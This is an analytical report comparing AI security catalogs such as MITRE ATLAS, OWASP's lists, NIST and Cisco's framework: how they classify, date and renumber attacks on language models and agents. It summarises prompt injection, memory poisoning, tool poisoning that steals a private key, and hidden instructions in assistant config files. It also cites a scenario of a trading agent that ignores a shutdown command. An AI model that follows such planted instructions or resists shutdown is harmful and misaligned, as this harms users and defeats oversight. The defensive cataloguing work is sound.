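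Some vulnerabilities are tied to one medium. The ATLAS cases include attacks on systems that recognize images. In one, face-swapped video defeated a bank-style identity check. In another, altered logos fooled one image model in a detector of fake websites, although the detector's other components caught the sites. OWASP's list omits such attacks mostly because its title limits it to applications built on language models.

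OWASP risks that are rare in ATLAS are the hardest gap to interpret. Misinformation is a likely example, because ATLAS is a catalog of attacks and a model can give a false answer without an attacker. A risk could also be rare in ATLAS because few researchers have submitted a case, which would be little evidence of how often it occurs.

The first two gaps are therefore mostly differences in purpose, and only the third could reveal something that a catalog should contain. The result also depends on how many categories a coder may assign to each case. EchoLeak would count once under prompt injection alone, but three times if the coder could add information disclosure and improper output handling. EchoLeak was probably not in the sample, because ATLAS had exactly 52 case studies from early February to late March 2026, and MITRE added the one on EchoLeak in June.

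The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* compares whole catalogs instead of cases, rating each catalog on seven dimensions. Its table also includes AI companies' guidelines, which get "partial" on six dimensions and "no" on the last.

| Dimension | ATLAS | NIST | OWASP | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
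| Life cycle | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Multiple agents and tools | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Multiple media | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Unified integration | No | Partial | No | Yes |

Cisco gives its own framework full marks, but four of the table's seven dimensions closely match the design principles Cisco set for itself. If MITRE had drawn up the table, it might have also judged frameworks on links to real incidents and levels of evidence, and Cisco would have scored lower.

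At least one rating was wrong when Cisco published it in December 2025. ATLAS had included an entry for attacks through a model's plugins since October 2023. In September 2025, MITRE renamed it "AI Agent Tool Invocation" and added entries for discovering an agent's tools, collecting data from them and using them to send data out. Cisco's reference list gives December 13 as the date it visited the ATLAS website, more than ten weeks after those changes. Cisco's "No" was fair for attacks between agents but not for tools, and because one row covered both, a partial gap appeared as a complete one. Cisco's appendix is more accurate, since the only gap it lists in ATLAS's coverage of agents is "agentic system orchestration", which means how agents work together.

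Two more of Cisco's criticisms are too strong. Cisco gives ATLAS a "no" for multiple media, although the catalog had long included attacks on facial recognition. It also says ATLAS does not prescribe controls, but the September edition listed 26 mitigations. These are suggestions, so the claim is defensible only if "prescribe" means "require".

Independent researchers also produce uneven crosswalks. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) proposes a gateway that checks a user's identity and permissions before an agent can use a tool. The paper matches eight classes of attack to OWASP's list for language model applications, ATLAS and Cisco's taxonomy. The classes come from a study in which 20 researchers tested live agents for two weeks. One class, sending data out through an agent's tools, is matched only to an entry in Cisco's taxonomy, although ATLAS has an entry with almost the same name. The paper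 also says all three catalogs lack an entry for repudiation, where someone can deny an action because the records are missing or altered. That may be right, but another OWASP project has an entry for it.

### Two lists of agent risks within OWASP

OWASP has two lists of ten risks for agents. One is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The other is part of AIVSS, a project that scores the severity of agent risks by adjusting a CVSS score for features such as autonomy. AIVSS version 0.8 lists ten "core security risks" from most to least severe, as judged by experts, and maps them to the Top 10 in an appendix. The table below matches the entries by their names and descriptions.

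| AIVSS core risk | Closest entry in the Top 10 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool misuse | 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | AIVSS includes impostor tools and hostile tool descriptions |
| 2. Access control violation | 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The Top 10 combines permissions and identity |
| 3. Cascading failures | 8. Cascading failures | Five places apart |
| 4. Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | AIVSS covers coordination as well as messages |
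| 5. Identity impersonation | 3. Identity and privilege abuse | AIVSS gives impersonation its own entry |
| 6. Memory and context manipulation | 6. Memory and context poisoning | Little difference |
| 7. Insecure interaction with critical systems | None | AIVSS defines the risk by what the agent is connected to |
| 8. Supply chain and dependency risk | 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Four places apart |
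| 9. Untraceability | None | OWASP dropped a similar entry when it drew up the Top 10 |
| 10. Goal and instruction manipulation | 1. Agent goal hijack | Last in AIVSS, first in the Top 10 |
| None | 5. Unexpected code execution | AIVSS treats it as an example of tool misuse |
| None | 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | No separate entry in AIVSS |
| None | 10. Rogue agents | AIVSS has a rogue trading agent as an example of tool misuse |

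Six risks in AIVSS and the Top 10 match roughly one to one. Two other AIVSS entries share one Top 10 entry, and five entries across the two lists have no direct equivalent. Much of the mismatch comes from different choices about how to split and merge risks. For example, an agent that runs an attacker's code is also misusing a tool if it runs the code through an interpreter. Someone who counted "tool misuse" under both lists would get different totals from the same incidents.

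The order differs more than the content. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones, and the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. If the six one-to-one matches are ranked from 1 to 6 within each list, the squared differences add up to 50, so ρ = 1 − 300/210, or about −0.43. The two lists rank these risks in somewhat opposite orders. Six items are too few to rule out chance, but they provide no evidence that the lists agree.

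Goal manipulation may rank differently in the two lists because the experts were asked different questions. An attacker who changes an agent's goal does no damage until the agent acts, usually through a tool. Experts asked about severity may therefore attribute the damage to tool misuse, while experts asked what to fix first may choose goal manipulation because it makes the later steps possible. But a developer who finds both lists on OWASP's websites could easily take them as competing answers to the same question.

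OWASP says some repetition among the AIVSS entries is intentional because agent risks overlap and reinforce each other. This helps a reader who looks up one risk and wants everything relevant in one place, but the catalog doesn't give each item the single place that Bishop and Bailey needed for counting.

The same document notes that agentic AI still has no widely accepted definition, which affects where EchoLeak belongs. Fortune calls Copilot an agent, but in this attack Copilot only searched for information and wrote an answer. OWASP distinguishes a model that serves as a component from a model that acts, so EchoLeak could belong mainly to the list for language model applications.

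### Whether an entry needs an attacker

AIVSS includes harm that no attacker intended. In one scenario, a trading agent misinterprets an instruction and starts making risky, unauthorized trades. It ignores the command to shut down, and staff have to disconnect it from the network. In another, an agent with broad permissions misinterprets a request to clear a cache and deletes the computer's main directory. OWASP notes that prompt injection could cause the same deletion.

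Neither accident would qualify for ATLAS or NIST's taxonomy, because both require an adversary. CVE requires only that someone could exploit the flaw, even if no one has. Microsoft's taxonomy includes both attacks and accidents.

The same mistake by an AI assistant can be classified differently depending on whether an attacker exploits it. In MITRE's example for CWE-1434, an assistant recommends a software package that doesn't exist. If the developer's program simply fails to build, OWASP would call this misinformation, and Cisco has a category for hallucinations. ATLAS has no entry for the false recommendation by itself. Its entries cover an adversary who looks for names that models tend to invent, then publishes malicious software under one of them.

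The best argument for including accidents is that the same controls often prevent both accidents and attacks. An agent that needs a person's approval to delete a live database is safer whether the request comes from a hostile email or the agent's own misunderstanding. An investigator who finds the database gone may not know at first whether it was an attack or an accident, and a catalog limited to attacks would be of little help until they find out.

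The argument for keeping accidents and attacks apart is that attackers choose their inputs. Suppose one email in a million happens to contain wording that makes an assistant delete its files. A company that receives 10,000 emails a day would expect this to happen about once every 100 days. An attacker who knows the wording can trigger the deletion with the first email, and can change the wording after the company blocks it. A test on ordinary emails could therefore show that accidents are rare while revealing almost nothing about the danger from an attacker.

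A catalog can satisfy both arguments by describing the failure once and recording separately whether someone caused it on purpose. Microsoft's division into safety and security comes close to this. Cisco's arrangement is less successful because it lists hallucinations under "objectives", which it defines as the goals or motives behind adversarial activity, and there is no such motive when a model makes a false promise to an honest user. A team could still find the entry easily, but a count of attacks by objective would also include errors.

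### Audience, mandate and commercial interest

Many of the differences in the EchoLeak table arise because the publishers write for different readers. Even if they agreed on every fact about the attack, they would have good reason to describe it differently for developers, analysts and administrators.

Catalogs also differ because they have different mandates. In one ATLAS case study, researchers from Lumia Security took login tokens from the memory of desktop applications for Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT. With a stolen token, an attacker could read and insert prompts into the victim's conversations. Microsoft replied that the attack didn't cross a security boundary that would merit a CVE identifier, because the attacker must already have access to the victim's computer. Anthropic closed the report for a similar reason, and OpenAI said it was up to Microsoft to fix the behavior. MITRE could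 still publish the case, since ATLAS records what attackers can do and doesn't require a vendor to accept responsibility.

Vendors can also disagree about who is responsible for the same attack. Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in the files that configure AI coding assistants. The maker of Cursor, one of the assistants, said this was the user's responsibility. GitHub, whose Copilot was also affected, added a warning about hidden text to its website. A catalog that listed only flaws acknowledged by vendors might include this attack for one product and not the other.

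Commercial interest most clearly affects names and comparisons. A security company gets more attention for discovering a new class of attack than for finding another case of an old one, which gave Aim Security a reason to prefer the name "LLM Scope Violation". Cisco had a similar reason to show gaps in every framework but its own. The Bard case and the history of ATLAS show that both companies overstated their claims, though a commercial motive alone doesn't make a claim false.

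How finely a catalog divides attacks also depends partly on who contributes to it. Zenity Labs reports that its attack on Copilot's answers about bank details led to several new ATLAS techniques, including "Gather RAG-Indexed Targets", which means finding out which data sources an assistant searches. A company that breaks its own demonstration into many steps tends to produce many entries, while an equally serious attack that nobody has studied as closely may have only one.

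Catalogs classify a hostile tool description differently partly for this reason. MITRE lists it under persistence, as *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, because the attacker keeps influencing the agent through a tool it already uses. AIVSS treats it as tool misuse. Cisco lists tool poisoning under the abuse of an agent's actions and integrations. A crosswalk can connect the three entries, but counts based on them still aren't comparable, because each entry also covers other attacks.

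Audience, mandate and commercial interest don't explain every difference. OWASP's two lists for agents come from the same nonprofit and have similar readers, yet goal hijacking is first on one and last on the other. Their contributors had to decide how finely to divide the risks and whether to rank a cause or its effect, and they could reasonably have decided either way. Bishop and Bailey had found that classification schemes for operating systems left similar choices open, long before anyone sold protection for agents.

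## How much evidence a new attack class needs, and how entries change

Publishers who agree on how to divide attacks can still disagree about when to list a new one. MITRE will add a technique to ATLAS once someone has made it work in a laboratory, and OWASP's contributors can vote for a risk that has no known victims. A security team with little time might prefer a catalog of attacks that criminals have already used. Waiting for real attacks keeps out entries that may never matter, but people get no warning from the catalog until an attack has already had a victim.

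Prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool poisoning have all been first demonstrated and then added to more than one catalog since 2022. Their histories show how long publishers take to add a new attack class and what they seem to wait for.

### From the first demonstration to the first entry

In September 2022, people showed on social media that a few typed words could make an application built on a language model abandon its task. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" that month. In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection.

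OWASP ranked prompt injection first on its original list in August 2023. MITRE dates its ATLAS entry, which covers the direct and indirect forms, to October 25 of that year. NIST's January 2024 edition had a section on each form. HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, cites both sections in its catalog entry, *Prompt injection*. CWE added its entry in November 2024.

In May 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a hostile document or web page could make ChatGPT save false memories about its user. OpenAI closed the report, treating it as a safety problem instead of a security flaw. In September, Rehberger demonstrated a planted memory that made ChatGPT's Mac application send an attacker everything the user typed in later conversations. OpenAI blocked the leak. OWASP included this class of attack, called memory poisoning, in its February 2025 guide to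 threats against agents, and Microsoft added it to its taxonomy that April. The ATLAS entry dates from September 30, 2025.

The security company Invariant Labs described tool poisoning in April 2025. In its example, the description of a tool for adding two numbers included instructions for the agent to read the user's private key and pass it along as an extra input. OWASP's December 2025 list for agents covers poisoned tool descriptions in its supply chain entry. Vectra AI dates a related ATLAS technique, Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, to February 2026. MITRE added an entry for tool poisoning itself on March 30.

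The table gives the delays in months, counted from calendar month to calendar month. A dash means there is no confirmed date for a separate entry. CVE is missing because it lists single flaws, not classes.

| Attack | First demonstration | OWASP | ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 26 |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 21, in part |
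| Memory poisoning | May 2024 | 9 | 16 | – | – |
| Tool poisoning | April 2025 | 8, within a broader entry | 10 for publishing a poisoned tool, 11 for the attack itself | – | – |

OWASP was fastest in every row, but its figures for prompt injection and memory poisoning partly reflect when its volunteers started work, since neither the first list nor the guide to agents existed before then. CWE took longest over prompt injection, probably because its editors had to name the developer's mistake behind the attack, and people still disagree about what that mistake is.

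The ATLAS figures could be off by a few months, because MITRE's records give different dates for the same technique. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, which MITRE dated September 30, 2024, lists Discover LLM Hallucinations among the techniques already added, but the July 2026 data file says it was created on March 12, 2025. MITRE's update page lists "triggered" prompt injection, which waits for an event such as an incoming email, among the additions of September 2025, but the data file dates it to November 4. A two-month gap between two catalogs could therefore come from such errors, but the gap between 11 months and 26 is too large for them to explain.

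The starting dates also involve judgment. Greshake and colleagues had already planted an instruction in a test application's memory in 2023. Counting from their work would add 15 months to both delays for memory poisoning.

### What moved each attack forward

ATLAS requires only one working demonstration, and each of these attacks had one from the start. MITRE still took between 8 and 16 months to list them. The likely reason for the delay is that nobody had written the entries yet, since the evidence was already sufficient.

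Outside contributors did much of the writing. MITRE (2023) announced new techniques for attacking language models as joint work with Microsoft and based them on cases from that year. One case involved MathGPT, an application that used GPT-3 to answer math questions. A prompt injection exposed the application's GPT-3 API key, which an attacker could have used to run up charges on its account. In another case, a malicious website took control of a ChatGPT session through a plugin and extracted the conversation.

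Memory poisoning entered ATLAS through a joint project between Zenity and MITRE. Zenity lists the parent technique, AI Agent Context Poisoning, among the 14 entries they added together. Exactly 14 agent entries in the July file have the creation date September 30, 2025. The evidence for all 14 is unlikely to have become good enough on the same day, so the date mostly reflects when the project finished.

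A new technique can be added much faster when a contributor has a case ready. Microsoft described the SesameOp backdoor in early November 2025, and a case study from Zenity then led MITRE to add the technique AI Service API to ATLAS. The next few ATLAS entries date from November 25, so MITRE probably added this one within about three weeks of Microsoft's report.

Real attacks seem to have mattered most for tool poisoning. Researchers found the backdoor in the Postmark email tool in September 2025. Early in 2026, malicious skills for OpenClaw appeared in public registries, and MITRE cites a report on them in its entry on publishing poisoned tools. Invariant Labs' demonstration would have met ATLAS's evidence standard months before either event, but MITRE added the entries only after both.

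Names had a less consistent effect. The term "prompt injection" spread quickly because security specialists already knew SQL injection, but the comparison also encouraged the false hope that careful developers could prevent the new attack. The title of the ATLAS entry on tool poisoning still uses Invariant Labs' name for it. Memory poisoning has an equally clear name but took longer than the others to enter ATLAS.

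Vendors' fixes don't appear to have led catalogs to add entries sooner. OpenAI blocked Rehberger's leak a year before MITRE listed the technique, and MathGPT's developers had dealt with their flaws before MITRE announced its new entries. A fix may even make a problem seem solved when part of it remains. OpenAI's fix stopped the stolen text from being sent out, but hostile content could still plant memories, which is the part a catalog needs to describe.

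Three histories are too few to rank these influences. In ATLAS, though, the clearest pattern is that an entry appears when a contributor submits it, so attacks that interest an active contributor are likely to get entries sooner.

### Whether early entries turn out to matter

There would be a good case for waiting to add attacks to a catalog if most early entries described attacks that criminals never used. MITRE's July file allows a rough check because it gives each technique a creation date and a maturity level, which is "realized" if a real attacker has used the technique. The table counts techniques in three consecutive groups, leaving out sub-techniques.

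| Created | What the techniques mainly cover | Techniques | Realized by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Language models (AML.T0051 to T0057) | 7 | 4 |
| March 2025 | Language models and the document stores they search (T0059 to T0071) | 13 | 1 |
| September 2025 | Agents (T0080 to T0086) | 7 | 1 |

The oldest group has the highest share of realized techniques, as expected if real use takes time to appear. But two of its four realized techniques are phishing and the theft of badly stored credentials, which criminals were using long before language models. Excluding those leaves two realized techniques out of five. The only realized technique from March 2025 is writing a prompt for use in an attack, which almost any attack on a language model requires.

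Most early entries still have no recorded use by a real attacker, and some may never have any. Two techniques that MITRE added on the same day in November 2025, both with Zenity's help, show how hard it is to predict which ones attackers will use. By July 2026, an attacker had used one of them, destroying data through an agent's tools. The other, planting hostile content in data that an agent's tools retrieve, was still at the lowest level, although it seems at least as useful to a criminal.

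An entry can be worth having even if it will probably never matter. Suppose *p* is the chance that attackers will use a technique against a company, *L* is the loss that an early warning would prevent, and *c* is the cost of reviewing the entry. The warning is worth its cost when:

p × L > c

If *p* is one in 13 and a review costs $500 in staff time, the warning pays for itself when it would prevent a loss of more than $6,500. A serious theft of company data can easily cost more than that. The chance for any one company is lower than one in 13, because attackers may use a technique without trying it on that company. If the chance is one in 1,000, the loss must exceed $500,000. A company can also skip entries for features its agents don't have, which reduces the cost of reviewing a long list.

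Delaying a warning until everyone agrees that something is a flaw can harm users. Ray, software for running AI workloads across many computers, had a function that accepted jobs without checking whether the sender had permission. Security scans left it out because people disputed whether it was a feature or a vulnerability. MITRE reports that unknown attackers used the function for seven months to steal information and mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion. The case did not require a new attack class, since missing authorization is an old kind of mistake.

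On balance, listing an attack early with a label for the evidence is better than waiting. Readers can then look the attack up, and those who want only proven attacks can filter by label. This works only if the publisher keeps the labels up to date, which MITRE has not always done. Almost three years after listing the extraction of a model's hidden instructions, it still rates the attack as only "feasible", although CVE has a record of a real product whose assistant disclosed its hidden instructions.

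Memory poisoning is harder to rate. MITRE rated it "demonstrated" in July 2026, one level below "realized". But Microsoft had reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, and that these instructions told people's assistants to remember the company as a trusted source. That would make the technique "realized" only if a company doing aggressive marketing counts as a threat actor.

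### OWASP's reused numbers

OWASP numbers the entries on its list of risks for language model applications by rank, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. LLM07 was Insecure Plugin Design in 2023, System Prompt Leakage in 2025, and, according to Invicti, Misinformation in 2026. The 2026 edition renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure, widened its scope, and moved it to LLM08, which covered vector and embedding weaknesses in 2025.

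Reassigning entry numbers can make a crosswalk wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose a company recorded in 2025 that its spending cap protects against LLM10, which then meant unbounded consumption. LLM10 now means improper output handling, which a spending cap does not prevent. Only LLM01 and LLM02 kept their meanings, so eight of the crosswalk's ten rows would be wrong. Software would not report an error, because all ten numbers still exist.

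Including the year in the reference, as in "LLM10:2025", prevents the mistake. HITRUST's *Prompt injection* does something similar by citing the 2023 and 2025 editions of OWASP's list separately.

TrustThink's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* (2025) summarizes the 2025 edition but mentions "insecure output handling" and "model denial of service", which are names from the 2023 edition. OWASP had changed them to "improper output handling" and "unbounded consumption" by 2025, so someone who searched the new list for either old name would not find it.

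### How ATLAS entries change

An ATLAS technique usually keeps its number when its name changes. For example, AML.T0053 was called LLM Plugin Compromise until MITRE renamed it AI Agent Tool Invocation.

Other names changed when MITRE replaced "ML" with "AI" throughout the catalog. For example, AML.T0015 is called Evade ML Model in an older copy of the data at CIRCL and is now called Evade AI Model. A program that matches entries by number would be unaffected, but one that looked for the old name, or for the old tactic label "ml-model-access", would find nothing.

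An entry's definition can also change while its number stays the same. An earlier version of MITRE's tool poisoning entry, AML.T0110, defined the technique as "compromising benign tools" that an agent already used. Since July 31, 2026, the definition has also included tools that were malicious when first published. A company that checked its defenses against the earlier version may have looked only for trusted tools that later changed. Its crosswalk still cites the right number, but now appears to cover attacks the company never considered.

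Reorganizing entries causes more visible damage. On the same day in July, MITRE grouped poisoned datasets, models and tools under a new technique, AML.T0115. The number for publishing a poisoned tool, AML.T0104, had existed for only about six months. It is now gone, as are the older numbers for publishing poisoned datasets (AML.T0019) and poisoned models (AML.T0058).

The July file has no entry for 14 of the 99 technique numbers from AML.T0017 to AML.T0115. MITRE seems not to reassign these numbers to new techniques. A reader who looks up an old number therefore finds nothing, which is inconvenient but safer than finding the wrong technique.

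Links between two catalogs can go wrong when only one of them changes. MITRE's July file links the ATLAS tactic Defense Evasion to TA0005 in ATT&CK. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), TA0005 now belongs to Stealth, which covers hiding while security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment covers disabling those tools. ATLAS lists Modify AI Agent Configuration, which can turn off an agent's security settings, under Defense Evasion. An analyst who follows the link from that technique arrives at Stealth, although Defense Impairment is the better match.

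### Pinning a crosswalk to stated versions

OWASP changed its approach to these problems in 2026. The 2025 edition had links to other frameworks in every entry. Invicti reports that OWASP replaced them with one appendix, which matches all ten risks to stated versions of nine frameworks:

- MITRE's ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE
- two NIST documents on managing AI risk, the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1
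- the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix
- OWASP's own Top 10 for Agentic Applications, its guidance on data security for generative AI, and its AIVSS scoring system

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, is not among the nine.

Later changes can't make a mapping false if it is pinned to a version. If OWASP matched a risk to AML.T0104 in a stated edition of ATLAS, a reader can open that edition and see what OWASP meant. A single appendix is also easier to check than links scattered across ten entries, but ten risks and nine frameworks still make 90 combinations to review.

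But a pinned mapping soon refers to old versions. OWASP dates the list to August 3, 2026, three days after MITRE reorganized the ATLAS entries on poisoned datasets, models and tools. Unless OWASP updated the appendix in those three days, part of it was out of date when it was published. ATT&CK and CWE had new versions by the end of October. A reader who wants the current entry has to go from OWASP's risk to the pinned version, then find out what has happened to that entry since.

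A crosswalk that OWASP can update between editions would save readers some of this work. OWASP published a separate Industry Framework Crosswalk on September 1, about four weeks after the list. It connects OWASP's guidance to established frameworks for security, risk and compliance. But if OWASP updates it often, a company will also have to record which version it used.

Pinning protects other people's references to OWASP only if those people also pin them. A vendor that writes "LLM07" without a year can still confuse its customers, even if OWASP has prepared the appendix carefully.

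### Release frequency and retired entries

The catalogs change at such different speeds that any crosswalk between them soon needs attention.

| Catalog | Releases | What happens to a number when its entry moves or goes |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 2023, November 2024 and August 2026, with a revision in October 2023 | It usually passes to another risk |
| MITRE ATLAS | Updates in 18 different months from June 2021 to October 2025; monthly releases in 2026 | It survives a change of name, but can disappear in a reorganization |
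| MITRE ATT&CK | Every April and October | MITRE marks the entry as revoked or deprecated |
| NIST AI 100-2 | January 2024 and March 2025, with a draft successor in November 2026 | A new edition replaces the whole document |
| CWE | Usually several a year | It stays with the old entry, which MITRE marks as deprecated |
| CVE | Continuous | It is permanent, even if the program rejects the record |

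Before 2026, MITRE updated ATLAS about every three months on average, but one gap lasted seven months. Some entries apparently exist in MITRE's data for months before the public sees them. MITRE dates the Command and Control tactic to April 2024, for example, but lists no update between March and October of that year.

OWASP left almost 21 months between its last two editions, which gave companies time to build training and tests around the same ten risks. But in that time MITRE created its first large set of agent entries, and Invariant Labs described tool poisoning. OWASP responded by publishing its separate list for agents instead of revising the existing one.

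Monthly releases let MITRE add an attack soon after a contributor submits it. But users then have twelve sets of changes to check each year, and a company that reviews its detection rules annually will usually be working from old definitions. The best way to help users keep up is to publish a record of changes that a program can read. MITRE does this with each ATT&CK release, and also publishes a version for people. ATLAS has an update page and lists when each entry was created and last changed, but the July file doesn't link AML.T0104 to the number that replaced it.

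Good records will matter more as people use software for this work. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes plans for an ATLAS AI agent that will use a graph of the catalog's contents. If the graph contains an outdated link, the agent could give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks.

MITRE also prepares ATT&CK's users for large changes. It explained on its blog in March 2026 that it would split Defense Evasion, and it published guidance on moving to the new tactics when the change took effect in April. OWASP gave its users less help in November 2024, when it dropped Insecure Plugin Design and Model Theft from its list. It moved parts of both into other entries, so a company with an old crosswalk had to work out where each part had gone.

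Keeping a retired entry on record also lets maintainers restore it. In October 2026, MITRE restored an ATT&CK technique for delivering malicious mobile applications. The technique had last appeared in version 11, more than four years earlier.

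## Whether gaps in the catalogs weaken defenses

A gap in a catalog matters only if defenders rely on the catalog. People who worry about gaps point to five groups that do. Testers turn entries into test cases. Developers of guardrails, which are programs that screen what enters and leaves a model, use entries as training labels. Vendors advertise how many entries their products cover, auditors ask companies about them, and insurers consult them when deciding what to insure. An attack missing from the catalog could get past all five groups without anyone looking for it.

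No known study compares how secure a system is with and without a given catalog. Companies have used ATT&CK for much longer than any catalog for agents, yet Virkud and colleagues' 2023 poster, *How do Endpoint Detection Products Make Use of MITRE ATT&CK?*, started from the observation that it "remains unclear" how far building ATT&CK into security products had improved real-world security.

A catalog entry helps stop an attack only if someone writes a test for it, the test finds a problem, and the fix works. The evidence covers these steps separately. If each step independently succeeded half the time, a new entry would protect one vulnerable system in eight.

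### Listed attacks that nobody tests

Testers build tests from catalogs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes automated tools that generate hostile prompts for known risks, such as those on OWASP's lists. Researchers also use catalogs to choose defenses. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) picks a sample of controls to represent OWASP's risks for agents, though it also spreads the controls across different trust boundaries.

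Failure First, a project that attacks AI models to study how they fail, published a matrix that compares 36 families of attack with three catalogs and three open-source testing tools.

| Catalog or tool | Families covered, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 22 |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025) | 19 |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 19 |
| PyRIT (testing tool) | 5 |
| Garak (testing tool) | 4 |
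| DeepTeam (testing tool) | 3 |

Of the 36 attack families that Failure First used from its own experiments, 23 involve robots or reasoning about physical actions. The three tools have no attacks of that kind, so the families they cover must be among the other 13. For a company whose agent only handles email, the tools cover 23% to 38% of the relevant families, well above the published 9% to 14%. The published percentages, however, fit a total of 35 families, not 36.

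Frameworks rank differently when they are scored against a different set of threats. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored frameworks against 193 threats to agents and ranked OWASP's work on agents first, at 65.3%, while ATLAS scored 52.8%.

The matrix suggests that the larger shortfall is in testing, whatever the exact percentages. Failure First says the three tools together cover fewer than a dozen families, so at least 11 of the 22 families in ATLAS have no test in any of them. If MITRE added entries to ATLAS, a company that relies on these tools would gain nothing until someone wrote tests for those entries.

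Ten of the 36 families appear in none of the six catalogs and tools. Some of these may matter a great deal, but a missing family isn't always dangerous. One of the ten covers attempts to make a robot move in physically unsafe ways, and the models in Failure First's tests refused them every time.

Academic benchmarks are also narrow. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) checked ten agent benchmarks against eight measures of how securely a platform is designed. Six of the measures appeared in none of the benchmarks, and the other two appeared only in part. For example, no benchmark tested whether an agent needs fresh authorization when it changes its plan. The benchmarks mostly measure how often attacks succeed, which is useful for comparing models but less useful for deciding how to build the system around them.

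A catalog can help people notice gaps in their tests. *CWE-bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find and repair software flaws, reports that several earlier benchmarks covered only memory errors in two programming languages, which fall under one to four of the ten categories on OWASP's web list. The new benchmark includes 185 weaknesses from CWE and covers all ten categories. Its designers could see what earlier tests had missed by comparing them with an independent list, but they couldn't have found gaps in the list itself this way.

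### What guardrails can detect

Guardrails depend on categories more directly than tests do. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), by a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guardrail that checks one user request or agent response at a time. The team drew on OWASP's guidance to define 185 risk variants and trained the guardrail on examples of each.

The team then compared its taxonomy with three OWASP documents. The taxonomy covers 8 of the 10 risks on the list for language model applications and 6 of the 10 on the list for agents. It also covers 8 of the 17 items that the team counts in OWASP's longer guide to agent threats. The first version of that guide had 15.

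The missing items fall into three groups. Some involve several agents, such as cascading failures and poisoned messages between agents. Others involve architecture and management, including isolation, logging and the supply chain. The rest involve the model's own abilities, such as misinformation. The team left them out because a guardrail can't reliably detect them from a single message. OWASP had listed all of them, so these gaps come from the guardrail's design. In this case, a buyer can use the catalog to see what else to protect.

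However, the team's categories limited what it measured. For one test, the team kept only samples from five public benchmarks that matched one of its own categories and showed the risk in a single request. The largest version of the guardrail scored 91.3% on F1, a measure that combines how many attacks a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct. That score doesn't measure how the guardrail handles attacks outside the team's categories, because the team had removed them. Adding a new kind of risk to the guardrail requires training a small extra classifier, so someone has to define the risk first.

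King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a defense against an unlisted attack in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, many of which included an attack. The recordings included the agent's messages and its tools' requests to the kernel (the core of the operating system), such as requests to open a file or connect to another computer.

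The attacks represent 11 of 25 OWASP categories and three more in part, which together make up the paper's headline figure of 14. King and colleagues count a category as represented if the data include even one attack of that kind. They didn't test systems with several agents.

To test detectors on unfamiliar kinds of attack, the researchers divided the attacks into seven families. They trained each detector on six families and tested it on the seventh, repeating this until each family had been left out once. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random session in which no attack took effect. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. The best detector used only evidence from the kernel and averaged 0.922 on the families left out of its training.

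Detection seemed to get worse when a family of attacks was missing from the training data. With both kinds of evidence and every family in training, the average score was about 0.93 across twelve types of attack. With one family missing, it was about 0.85 across the seven detectors the researchers trained. The two averages cover different sets of detectors, so the difference is only a rough estimate of how much a gap weakens detection.

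The detectors probably still worked because different attacks lead to similar actions, such as reading a password file and then contacting an outside computer. An attack unlike the other six families could be much harder to detect. Some attacks also leave no trace in either kind of evidence. For example, if a tool returns a false answer, the session can look normal. Adding that attack to a catalog wouldn't help these detectors, which would need another source of evidence.

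### Counting covered entries

Vendors' claims of coverage depend heavily on what they count as coverage. Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage* maps the company's security product to OWASP's two Top 10 lists. The product helps with all 20 entries, but the customer is responsible for part of each one. For insecure communication between agents, the product screens messages that the customer sends through it, but the customer has to verify the agents' identities.

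By that count, Lakera covers all ten risks for agents, while SingGuard-NSFA covers six. This doesn't show that Lakera's product stops more attacks. SingGuard-NSFA counts only risks that its guardrail can detect in one message, whereas Lakera counts several kinds of partial contribution. Lakera's table is useful because it lists the customer's share of the work, but a salesperson could easily leave that out and cite only the score of ten out of ten.

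ATT&CK shows what can happen when such counts become common. Virkud, Inam and colleagues, in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, found at least 19 security vendors using ATT&CK in their advertising. They also cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge the products they had deployed. Consultants audit companies' ATT&CK coverage, and the paper suggests that insurers may soon consider it when setting premiums.

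The researchers examined the detection rules in three commercial products as of October 2022. Each product had rules for between 48% and 55% of ATT&CK's 191 techniques. Without the rules for low and medium risks, which busy analysts are less likely to act on, coverage fell to about 25%.

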